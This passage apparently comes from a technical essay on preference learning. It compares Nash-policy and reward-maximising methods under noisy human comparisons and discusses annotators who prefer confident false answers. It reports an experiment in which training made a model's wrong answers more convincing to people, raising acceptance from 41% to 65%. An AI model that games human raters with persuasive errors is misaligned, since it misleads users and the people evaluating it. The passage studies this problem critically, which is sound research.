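If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 51% of the comparisons. A is then the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives A. The reward maximiser does too, because both methods follow the majority when there are only two responses. Neither method can distinguish this population from one in which the 49% who prefer B barely mind getting A.

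Inconsistent choices help here, because people choose less consistently when they care less. With β = 5, the 51% choose A only 62% of the time, while the 49% almost never do. A then wins just 32% of comparisons, and both methods choose B. A, the harmful response, wins only if β is above about 39, where someone with a preference of only 0.1 follows it 98% of the time. The distortion limit also grows with β because people's choices reveal less about how much they care when they choose more consistently.

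Asking each person for several comparisons could reveal more, but only if the method uses the fact that those answers came from the same person. The limit on distortion still applies to methods that rarely give a response that loses to all the others, including RLHF and the game. No analysis of comparisons can account for people who never make them, such as someone harmed by advice that a user was happy to receive.

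### Raters who prefer persuasive errors

Perfectly measured preferences still include people's mistakes. If 60% of annotators choose a confident false answer over a cautious true one, the Nash policy always gives the false one. Better annotator training might lower this share to 52% without changing the policy, but at 48% the policy would switch completely to the true answer.

This helps when only a minority of annotators is fooled. If 45% are fooled, their errors have no effect on the equilibrium, whereas a policy that matched the spread of preferences would repeat those errors 45% of the time. But training searches among many ways of writing a false answer, and the most persuasive version may fool far more people than an ordinary mistake would.

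In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, described at the start, training raised the share of wrong answers people accepted from 41% to 65%. The policy learned from a reward, so this isn't a test of the game. But the game also makes an answer more likely when people prefer it, so it creates the same incentive to persuade them.

The judges in that experiment saw one answer at a time. Seeing a correct answer alongside the false one might have made them more suspicious, so fewer people might be fooled in a comparison than in that experiment. Seeing two solutions didn't protect the judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics test, but that judge was a language model, and people may react differently.
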